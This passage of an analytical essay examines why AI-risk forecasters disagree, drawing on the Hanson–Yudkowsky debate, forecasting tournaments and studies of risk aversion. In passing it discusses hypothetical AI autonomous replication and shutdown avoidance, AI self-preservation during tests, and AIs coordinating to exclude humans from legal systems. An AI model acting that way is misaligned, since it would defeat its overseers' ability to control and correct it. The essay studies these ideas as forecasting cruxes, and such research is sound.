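The trusting person's estimate for each step is only about three times the distrustful person's. Multiplying the steps widens the gap, as it did in the earlier six-step example, and here it reaches about thirtyfold. The two people have read the same arguments and agree on the base rate. A single difference in *w* changes all three answers, as the common-cause explanation requires.

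Under the formula, changing *w* moves an estimate more when the argument's figure is further from the base rate. Raising *w* by 0.1 adds a tenth of that distance, which is 7.5 percentage points for the first estimate, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Where the argument and the record agree, *w* makes no difference. If this disposition is at work, people should disagree most, other things being equal, on the questions where theory departs furthest from experience.

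Real people may not reason this way. Some who distrust abstract arguments may have no settled probability of catastrophe and just give a number when surveyed.

### Reasons to distrust a good argument

A long argument can fail at any step. Karnofsky's example is Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of future revival, which rests on ten propositions that Hanson considers 50–80% likely. The combined probability would be about 11% if all ten were at the top of that range, and about 0.1% if all were at the bottom. It would fall to almost nothing if one of them actually had a probability of 1 in 100,000. It would also fall to almost nothing if Hanson had overlooked an eleventh, very unlikely condition, and a reader would not discover that by checking the ten he listed.

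The example is also a reason not to call people simply trusting or distrustful. Hanson wants more testing of abstractions about AI, yet he accepts a ten-step argument for cryonics. These positions are consistent, since a small chance of revival could be worth paying for, but they suggest that a person's trust may vary with the subject. Alexander likewise trusts his own reasoning in most fields but suspends it in fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common. If trust varies this much, measuring it in one field may not predict it well in another.

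Clever arguments are also easy to produce. Hanson points out that recent graduates are about as good at writing abstract essays as they will ever be, and that even their teachers struggle to make sense of those essays. He thinks educated people trust abstractions too much because society gives them much more status for using abstract ideas than for noticing when those ideas fail. The informal communities he enjoys test their concepts less than academics, who at least challenge one another's.

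Alexander gives the most general reason for distrust, which is that a convincing argument is no evidence if false arguments in the same field sound as convincing as true ones. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and people can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims of that kind. If they can also do so for 90% of false claims, hearing a convincing case leaves the probability at 5%. If they can do so for only 30% of false claims, the odds triple and the probability rises to about 14%. If they can do so for only 3%, it rises to about 61%. People who disagree about how often a convincing case can be made for a false claim will therefore respond differently to every argument they hear, whether it is about timelines, goals or society.

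Hanson is similarly cautious about when to act. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people should usually wait for a problem to appear in substantial form before trying to deal with it. He added that there can be exceptions, but that the case for making one rests mostly on arguments. Someone who gives little weight to arguments will therefore seldom see a reason to make an exception.

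### Does multiplying cautious estimates go too far?

The distrustful person in the table may have counted the same doubt three times. Suppose *w* is the probability that this style of reasoning works for AI at all. If it works, all three of the argument's figures apply, and the chance of catastrophe is 34%. If it fails, all three base rates apply, and the chance is 5% cubed, or about 0.01%. If *w* is 20%, the person should estimate about 0.2 × 34%, or nearly 7%, more than ten times the figure in the table.

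This happens because each step would be evidence about whether the argument is sound. At first the distrustful person gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound and the first step a 20% chance of happening. If the step then happened, it would strongly support the argument, because the step had an 80% chance if the argument was sound and only 5% by the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the argument is sound would rise to (0.2 × 80%) ÷ 20%, or 80%. The distrustful person should then give the second step a 57% chance, as the trusting person does, instead of 18%.

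With this shared kind of doubt, the trusting person's total would be about 27%, and the gap between the two people would shrink from thirtyfold to fourfold. But someone with separate doubts, who thinks for example that the theory of how AIs acquire goals is unsound whatever happens to timelines, is right to apply the discount again. Most people probably have both kinds of doubt, so the gap depends on how they combine their estimates as well as on how trusting they are.

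Multiplying probabilities is also wrong when several routes lead to the same outcome. In *True Sources of Disagreement* and a companion essay, both from December 2008, Yudkowsky argues that his case for a very rapid rise in AI capability has this form, since any one of three developments might be enough. AIs could speed up the research that improves them, small changes in brain design could bring large gains in ability, as they did between chimpanzees and humans, or an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that lawyers avoid giving juries several possible motives for a murder, even though it is more likely that one of them is true than that any particular one is.

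Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, and the argument gives each a 30% chance while the base rate is again 5%. With *w* = 0.8, each route gets 25%, and the chance that at least one happens is 58%. With *w* = 0.2, each gets 10% and the total is 27%. The same difference in trust now produces a twofold gap instead of a thirtyfold one. Overlooking a route also makes the estimate too low, whereas overlooking a necessary step makes it too high. A dispute over how much to trust argument can thus turn into a dispute over whether catastrophe needs every step to go wrong or only one.

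### Which track record?

Using a base rate requires choosing a reference class, and people who prefer track records can choose very different ones. This choice was a central issue in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson grouped advanced AI with the arrival of human brains, farming and industry, all of which he described as sudden increases in the rate of growth. Yudkowsky replied that grouping such different things came close to assuming the conclusion. He argues in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that a person needs some prior idea of what causes what to decide which cases are alike.

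He illustrates this with Socrates and the hemlock. One can predict that Socrates will die because other people who drank hemlock died. One can also predict it from the poison's chemistry and its effect on the junctions between nerves and muscles, even if nobody has ever drunk it. The first prediction works well because people are so similar. AI and farming are much less obviously similar in the ways that matter.

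Hanson answered that his concepts came from the economics of growth, where thousands of specialists had tested them for decades, and were not an arbitrary list of past events. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises his earlier rule as avoiding new abstractions that deal only with distant things. Yudkowsky objected that growth economists had studied only humans, so their concepts might fail for other kinds of minds. The rule has a similar limit, since an observer who knew only the animals that came before us would have had little evidence for testing ideas about human civilisation.

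Both men were therefore using abstractions, but they disagreed about which ones to trust. Hanson's reference class also had only three earlier members. Kokotajlo would call that an analogy, a weaker method, because a proper reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity. A reader who trusts abstraction less than either man could reject the whole discussion. The economics site Econlib (2013) published a comment of this sort. Its writer was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and held that observation teaches more about the world than imagination.

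*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises another problem with relying on historical trends, using the hypothetical example of a nuclear explosion that destroys the world economy within minutes. The explosion would break every trend in how fast economies have changed, but those trends have no bearing on whether such a bomb could cause human extinction. People know this because they understand bombs. Deciding whether a trend applies to AI likewise requires some understanding of AI, which depends partly on argument.

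Track records can still be useful. Kokotajlo himself likes reference classes and wants people to say which one they are using. But anyone who relies on past cases to predict an unprecedented event has to argue that those cases are the right ones. Yudkowsky said that if he had seen how a hundred planets in roughly our situation turned out, he would be talking about those planets instead.

### Reassuring arguments and alarming records

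Trust in abstract argument does not always make people more concerned about AI, because some arguments for safety are also abstract. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought humans could be safe even in an economy run mostly by AIs with varied motives, because the AIs would depend on the legal system for their own protection and could not coordinate to break its promises to humans. Hanson added that economists understand how entirely selfish creatures can cooperate, with somewhat more spending on policing. No observed case confirms this argument for AIs that far outnumber and outproduce people. Yudkowsky's reply, that AIs would have no trouble coordinating to exclude humans from the legal system, was equally abstract.

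A reader who readily trusts abstract arguments could be persuaded by alarming or reassuring ones. This disposition can therefore explain why worried answers go together only if the arguments people encounter are, on the whole, more alarming than the track records they compare them with. That is plausible for readers of the AI safety literature but less so for readers of growth economics.

Some track records are alarming as well. Kokotajlo mentions being torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. Most new technologies have left humanity alive, which suggests a low base rate for catastrophe. But the arrival of humans was much worse for other species. For instance, New Zealand's moa, a group of large flightless birds, died out within a few centuries of people settling there.

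A forecaster who chose such extinctions as the reference class might put the base rate for the last step in the table, society's failure to contain a dangerous AI, at 90% instead of 5%. If the argument's figure stayed at 60%, the trusting person would now estimate 66% and the distrustful person 84%. So among people who think of AI as a new species, those who trust abstract argument least could be the most worried.

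## Do worried and sceptical forecasters differ in their trust in argument?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters with opposing views of AI risk could try to change one another's minds. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The rest were experts, including AI researchers and people who study threats to humanity at think tanks. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

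The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. Differences in trust in abstract argument could explain this pattern, because armies have used nuclear weapons and diseases have killed millions of people, whereas the case for extinction by AI depends far more on theory. Career choice could also explain it, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to study its dangers.

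Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This fits the earlier weighting example, in which trust in argument makes no difference when the argument and the track record agree. But however much people trust abstract arguments, they also have less reason to moderate a forecast that nobody can score for decades.

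### Eight weeks of discussion

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the case for AI risk and needed longer to absorb it. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in the smaller project that identified the four cruxes described earlier. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of 11 people. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

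Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

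| | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics were responsible for little of this change. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because of policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to react.

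Unfamiliarity with the arguments poorly explains the gap that remained after eight weeks. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its list for the other side closely matched that side's own. The sceptics could explain, for example, why an AI might seek power whatever its final goal, but they did not consider this strong evidence that one would. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, so a deeper kind of misunderstanding may have remained after the calls.

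### What each group counted as evidence

Many of the disagreements were about more than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group was more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help forecast the future. One sceptic distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Another thought that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics.

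The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They expected companies and consumers to take a long time to adopt new technology, and people to react when AI became threatening. Three of them named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other group. The concerned participants thought AI would change the world so radically that base rates offered little guidance. One said that the future could unfold in a great many ways, very few of which left humans alive.

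Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

These findings are the closest thing to direct evidence that trust in abstract argument separates the two sides. But the concerned group also used historical evidence, the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often this had happened, as someone who relies on base rates should.

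Both groups also used long chains of reasoning. A concerned participant observed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. In the second calculation, a single failure is enough for catastrophe, so the concerned group's estimate of the risk can be far higher even if both groups trust chains of reasoning equally.

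### The crux on autonomous replication

The sceptics said they wanted real demonstrations of danger, and one of the project's questions was about such a demonstration. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether it or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild", outside a controlled test.

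The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.0% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. Their estimate of catastrophe would stay at 25% if it happened and fall to about 23% if it did not. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, but others thought it would be a good sign because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

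Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and looked for the question whose answer would most reduce each pair's disagreement. For 49 pairs, that question was a version of "Will evaluators find the abilities?" In a typical pair, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, the two would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If evaluators did not find them, the gap would shrink to about 19.2 points. The pair's combined forecasts gave a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, so the expected gap was 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than at the start. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction was 5.35%.

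The groups would therefore converge mainly because the concerned participants would become less worried if nothing happened. A dramatic demonstration would affect the sceptics more, but they thought one very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%. No question about the next few years could therefore have a large expected effect on that person's estimate, whatever their attitude to theory.

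Even after the demonstration, the median sceptic's estimate would still be 1%, 25 times lower than the median concerned participant's. Wanting to see the theory confirmed therefore cannot fully explain the sceptics' low estimates, unless they would also want separate confirmation of every later step. One sceptic questioned those later steps, saying that the abilities might be very weak, the AI might never harm anyone, and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

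The two groups may also have imagined different events. A person who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that outwits a government, while a sceptic may picture one that does little more than meet the wording of the question. Some of the difference in their responses would then come from what they already believed about AI rather than from how much evidence they demanded.

### Theoretical results that would reassure

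If concerned participants trust theory more, good theoretical news should reassure them more. Participants considered whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's at 0.1%.

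The median sceptic's estimate of 0.1% still had room to fall, since they would halve it to 0.05% if worldwide corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less. The sceptics would respond to reassuring news about investment but not about theory, as one would expect if they gave theory little weight. But a sceptic who thinks AI is unlikely to acquire dangerous goals in the first place would also see little value in a solution, however much they trusted theory.

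Trust in particular people complicates the comparison, because a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted. Such trust clearly affected answers to another question, about whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster from the tournament came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

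The organisers thought participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If they were right, each group trusted people who reasoned as they did to recognise good evidence, and doubted that the other group would. The two groups may have had different standards of evidence, or just ordinary loyalty to familiar experts.

### Distrust of theory or an expectation of slow change?

The sceptics accepted some dramatic claims about the future. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Nobody has observed such an AI, so people who dismissed every conclusion that went beyond experience would be unlikely to give this answer.

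The two groups' forecasts for the very long run were also surprisingly close. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each group's median probability that one of these would happen in a given period. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period.

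| Period | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The typical sceptic therefore thought a terrible outcome fairly likely but expected it to come later. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind AI's cognitive abilities, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

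A general distrust of theoretical arguments should have kept the sceptics' thousand-year figure low as well, since no track record covers a thousand years of advanced AI. Their answers fit better with a different disposition, an expectation of slow change, which could explain long timelines and confidence in society's response without any special view of abstract reasoning. It explains less about their views on extinction. The sceptics put the chance of an AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, compared with 12% for the concerned group, and many argued that killing every person would be extremely hard.

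The concerned participants also disagreed among themselves about what rapid economic growth would mean, despite their shared worry about AI. All 11 gave at least a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while no sceptic gave more than 11.2%. But six of the 11 thought such growth would make catastrophe by 2100 less likely, and the other five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. Some argued that growth on this scale would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

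### Conjectures about personality

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the sceptics tended to spend more time on each question, meet deadlines more often and communicate more by email than the concerned group. The organisers suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious, meaning more organised and dependable. Some early readers of the results guessed that the concerned group might be higher in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and an interest in unusual ideas. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so both suggestions are conjectures.

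The contrast between 80 and 31 hours is weak evidence that the sceptics were more conscientious. The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid for up to ten, so 80 hours was the most a participant could be paid for over eight weeks. They also suggested extra reading to the sceptics and invited them to sessions with experts. Many concerned participants worked on AI professionally and may have had less spare time, or less need to study the subject. Superforecasters also earn their reputation in long tournaments that reward persistence, so the sceptical group could be unusually diligent even if diligence is unrelated to views about AI.

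### Limits of a study of 22 people

The study's design makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to any disposition. All the concerned participants were domain experts, many of them from the same professional network, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments teach people to start from base rates, and AI safety research involves a great deal of theoretical argument, so either group could have acquired its standards of evidence through its work. Only two sceptics were domain experts, which is too few to separate the effect of occupation from that of a person's view of AI.

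Choosing people from opposite ends of a range also makes a weak relationship look strong. If trust in argument correlated at only 0.3 with concern about AI among all forecasters, it would account for 9% of the variation in concern. People 1.5 standard deviations above the average in concern would still score, on average, 0.9 standard deviations higher on trust than people 1.5 below it. An observer who met only these two groups could easily conclude that trust was the main difference between them.

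Rosenberg and colleagues inferred trust in argument from what participants wrote and said while defending their forecasts, rather than measuring it with a scale. The standards of evidence that participants stated could therefore be a result of their views about AI. Someone who rejects the case for AI risk for another reason may well call it too theoretical, and someone who accepts it has every reason to defend theoretical arguments. Even with a scale, groups of 11 would be so small that their average scores would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

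The conditional forecasts are also a poor measure of how a person responds to evidence, because they are unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their starting estimate. One participant gave 90% and another 6%.

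Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why the groups reason differently, and mention professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes. They would like to find out whether the same people also disagree about multi-step theoretical arguments in other debates, which would be a much better test of a disposition. A researcher could ask a large group of superforecasters, all with similar forecasting experience, to judge long arguments about economics or biology, and then check whether those who found the arguments more convincing also gave higher estimates of AI risk.

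### Which group has been more accurate?

Enough time has passed to score some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had 172 questions in all, and those 38 ranged from AI benchmarks to nuclear weapons and renewable energy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

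The superforecasters did worse than the experts on at least one AI forecast. They expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the superforecasters' date was ten years too late and the experts' was five. Assuming that the world changes slowly would have misled forecasters here.

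Because the two groups tied overall on short-range accuracy, their records give no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts, even though their median estimates of the chance of extinction by AI differed about eightfold. The Olympiad result slightly supports the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but it isn't direct evidence about whether AI will develop dangerous goals or whether people could contain it. It matters more for sceptics whose low estimates depended on timing. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, partly because they expected highly capable AI to take so long to arrive. Someone who reasons this way should raise their estimate if such AI arrives early, even if they trust abstract arguments no more than before.

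## Does caution raise estimates of catastrophe or only change decisions?

In decision theory, caution affects how people choose between options, not how likely they think each outcome is. If it worked only in this way, it could explain why two people disagree about slowing AI development, but not why the median concerned forecaster in the 2023 project put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. To explain that gap, caution would have to change people's beliefs, or at least the numbers they report.

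### Three kinds of caution

People can be risk-averse, like the engineer who chose delay in the earlier example, because each extra unit of a good thing matters less to them than the one before. A loss then hurts them more than an equal gain helps. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which discusses how AI agents should handle risk, focuses on a different reason, that people may care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about gaining the best one. Neither reason involves thinking the bad outcome is more likely.

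Ambiguity aversion means preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. The usual illustration is a 1961 thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins a prize, and many of them still prefer it when a black ball wins instead. They choose this way because they dislike not knowing the odds. No belief about the second urn could explain both choices, because that urn would need to hold fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

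Circumstances can change how averse people are to ambiguity. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that people are less averse to it when they expect to justify their decisions to someone else. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests ambiguity aversion in language models, cites human studies in which sadness made people more neutral about ambiguity. Even so, people's ambiguity aversion is about as stable over time as their attitude to risk, so it can count as a disposition.

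The precautionary principle is a policy rule about when to act. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow the principle while thinking the damage unlikely.

On the standard view, none of these attitudes should alter a probability. People should estimate the probability from the evidence, and use their preferences only afterwards, to weigh the possible outcomes and choose. A woman who insures her house against fire need not think a fire is more likely than her uninsured neighbour does.

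### Different choices with the same probability

Suppose a society can delay advanced AI and have an income of 100 for certain, or build it and have a 95% chance of 150 and a 5% chance of 1. Three people agree on these figures but differ in their aversion to risk.

A risk-neutral person values the gamble at its expected value, 0.95 × 150 + 0.05 × 1, or about 143. For someone with logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. Their expected utility from the gamble is 0.95 × ln 150 + 0.05 × ln 1, or 4.76, the same as from a certain income of about 117.

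Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as income rises. It is 0 for the risk-neutral person and 1 for the person with logarithmic utility. At 2, utility is −1 ÷ income, so the average utility of the gamble is −(0.95 ÷ 150 + 0.05 ÷ 1), or about −0.056, the same as that of a guaranteed income of about 18.

| Attitude to risk | Certain income as good as the gamble | Highest chance of disaster the person would accept |
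|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 143 | 34% |
| Logarithmic utility | 117 | 8% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 18 | 0.3% |

The most cautious person declines the gamble but doesn't think disaster is any likelier than the others do. The last column gives the chance of disaster at which each person would be indifferent between building and delaying. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 would refuse to build even at a 1% chance of disaster, while a risk-neutral person would build at 30%. A person who opposes building AI could therefore have a much lower P(doom) than one who supports it, so support for a pause is poor evidence of someone's P(doom).

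The economist Chad Jones has studied a real version of this choice. In his model, as described by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. Over 40 years, incomes would rise more than 50-fold, and the total risk would reach about 33%. Jones found that people with logarithmic utility would accept a substantial risk of AI ending humanity within that time. They tolerate more risk than the 8% in the table because the gain is so much larger. The result also requires treating extinction as a finite loss, since no gain could compensate for an infinite one.

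Ambiguity aversion can change a choice in a similar way. Suppose the person with logarithmic utility knows only that the chance of disaster is between 0 and 10%. In one standard model, an ambiguity-averse person judges an option by the worst probability in the range. At 10%, the gamble is worth about 91, so this person prefers delay, even though they would build at a known 5% and their best estimate could be 5% in both cases.

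Caution can also favour building AI, because delay may be risky too. A careless rival might build the technology first, or a pandemic might strike that AI could have prevented. Suppose delay has a 90% chance of bringing 100 and a 10% chance of bringing 1. For the most cautious of the three people, whose relative risk aversion is 2, delay is now worth only about 9, compared with 18 for building. That person now prefers building, without having become any more confident that AI is safe.

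### How caution can leak into the reported number

People sometimes let the consequences of being wrong influence their estimates. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Their probability should be the average, 10%. But suppose they regard underestimating the risk as three times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, and choose the number that minimises their expected loss. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error, they will report 15%.

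At 15%, there is a 75% chance that the true figure is lower and a 25% chance that it is higher. Raising the report slightly would add one unit of loss if the true figure is lower and remove three if it is higher, so the expected effects cancel (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). Expected loss falls as the report rises toward 15% and increases beyond it.

By the same calculation, someone with the same beliefs who fears false alarms, and regards overestimating as three times as bad as underestimating, will report 5%. An interviewer would record a threefold difference between two people who have the same view of the evidence.

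The gap can be much wider when people are unsure of the order of magnitude. Suppose both think the risk is between 0.01% and 10%, and consider each tenfold range within those limits equally likely. The person who fears underestimating would report about 1.8%, and the one who fears false alarms about 0.06%, a thirtyfold difference. This is still much smaller than the 250-fold gap between the medians in the 2023 project. Caution of this kind also can't move a reported estimate outside the range a person considers possible, so a sceptic who is sure the risk is below 0.2% will not report 25%, however much they fear underestimating it.

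If people shifted their estimates away from the error they feared on every crux, their answers would go together. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and two people think the chance of each, given the earlier ones, is somewhere between 40% and 80%. A person who fears underestimating would report 70% for each step, which multiplies to 34%. One who fears overestimating would report 50%, which multiplies to 12.5%. The first person's answers would be higher on all three steps, as they would if the two people had different beliefs.

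Worry could have a more direct effect on belief. Psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a tendency to find unclear or unpredictable situations distressing. According to *Mediating effect of fear of happiness between intolerance of uncertainty and anxiety*, people with this tendency regard possible bad events as threats, however unlikely. That would increase their distress about AI but leave their P(doom) unchanged. *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention* describes research in which they are also more likely to interpret incomplete information as threatening. If an AI system failed to shut down during a test, for example, they might attribute this to a drive for self-preservation, while someone else might attribute it to a badly worded instruction. Their interpretation would raise their estimate of the risk as well as their distress.

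Vividness can also raise an estimate, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. Someone who keeps imagining the worst outcome may find it more plausible without learning anything new.

Some people adjust the estimates they state because of how they expect their audience to react. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% may say 20% for fear that readers will take 10% to mean "it won't happen". A colleague with the same belief may say 2% for fear of looking like an alarmist. Public statements of P(doom) are especially prone to this, since the speaker usually wants to influence what people do.

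### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

The word "conservative" can describe a reluctance to forecast strange events or a policy of guarding against them. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A conservative forecast of its revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as many as expected, most of them in heavy trucks.

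He argued that people designing safe AI should think like the engineer. A safety method that works for an extremely powerful AI will probably also work for one that only controls traffic, but a method designed for the traffic AI may fail on a more powerful one. Someone can follow this advice and still think extremely powerful AI is unlikely, just as the engineer plans for the trucks without expecting them.

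People sometimes use conservatism about predictions as a reason not to take precautions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many experts said there was too little evidence that masks prevented infection, and they did not advise people to wear them. Their claims were conservative, but masks were cheap and might have worked, so conservatism about decisions would have favoured wearing them.

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of machine learning researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Some people who worry about AI complain that the field did not behave as if it faced a danger of that size. They say many researchers thought the outcome possible but were reluctant to take a strange prediction seriously, and were waiting for overwhelming evidence before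 changing what they did.

A rival explanation is that many researchers had no settled probability and gave a number only to answer the survey question. They would have considered abstract arguments about extinction such weak evidence that the possibility played no part in their thinking. If so, the relevant disposition is distrust of abstract argument rather than fear of making extreme predictions. The 48% may also exaggerate how worried the field was, because only about 17% of those contacted responded.

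The sceptics' forecasts in the 2023 project provide some support for this view. The lowest initial forecast among them was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, which someone afraid of extreme predictions would be unlikely to choose. The sceptics could still be reluctant to predict strange events, because giving extinction a tiny chance means expecting a familiar future.

Conservatism about predictions should push all of a person's answers towards a normal-looking future, with slow progress, controllable machines and a society that adapts. A habit of guarding against the worst should push the same answers the other way, if it affects probability estimates at all. A questionnaire with only the question "Are you a cautious person?" could therefore show no correlation with P(doom), even if caution strongly influenced both people with high estimates and people with low ones.

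### What surveys have measured

Studies of caution and AI have mostly asked about general support for AI or its effects on jobs. The largest sample comes from *Support for AI Development* by the sociologist Jason Jones (2024), who has surveyed 11 American adults a day online since April 2024. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had rated their willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10, and their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", scored from −3 to +3.

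Average support was 0.203 higher for each extra point of willingness to take risks (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). Two people four points apart on the risk question would differ in their support by about 0.8 on average, which is considerable for a single question that doesn't mention AI. For comparison, average support fell by about 0.5 over the two years of the survey, from 0.99 to 0.46. But the survey did not ask how likely a catastrophe was, so respondents who were less willing to take risks may have expected more harm or may only have been less willing to accept it.

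An experiment by Beatrice Magistro and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. In November 2023, they surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada from a volunteer panel run by the polling company YouGov, according to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*. To measure risk aversion, they offered each person a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. They classed those who chose the guaranteed payment as risk-averse, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026).

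Respondents also rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that the gap was clear only among the risk-averse, and that men and women who took the gamble gave similar ratings. But these ratings compare risks with benefits, and a risk-averse person could think the risks outweigh the benefits without considering harm any more likely.

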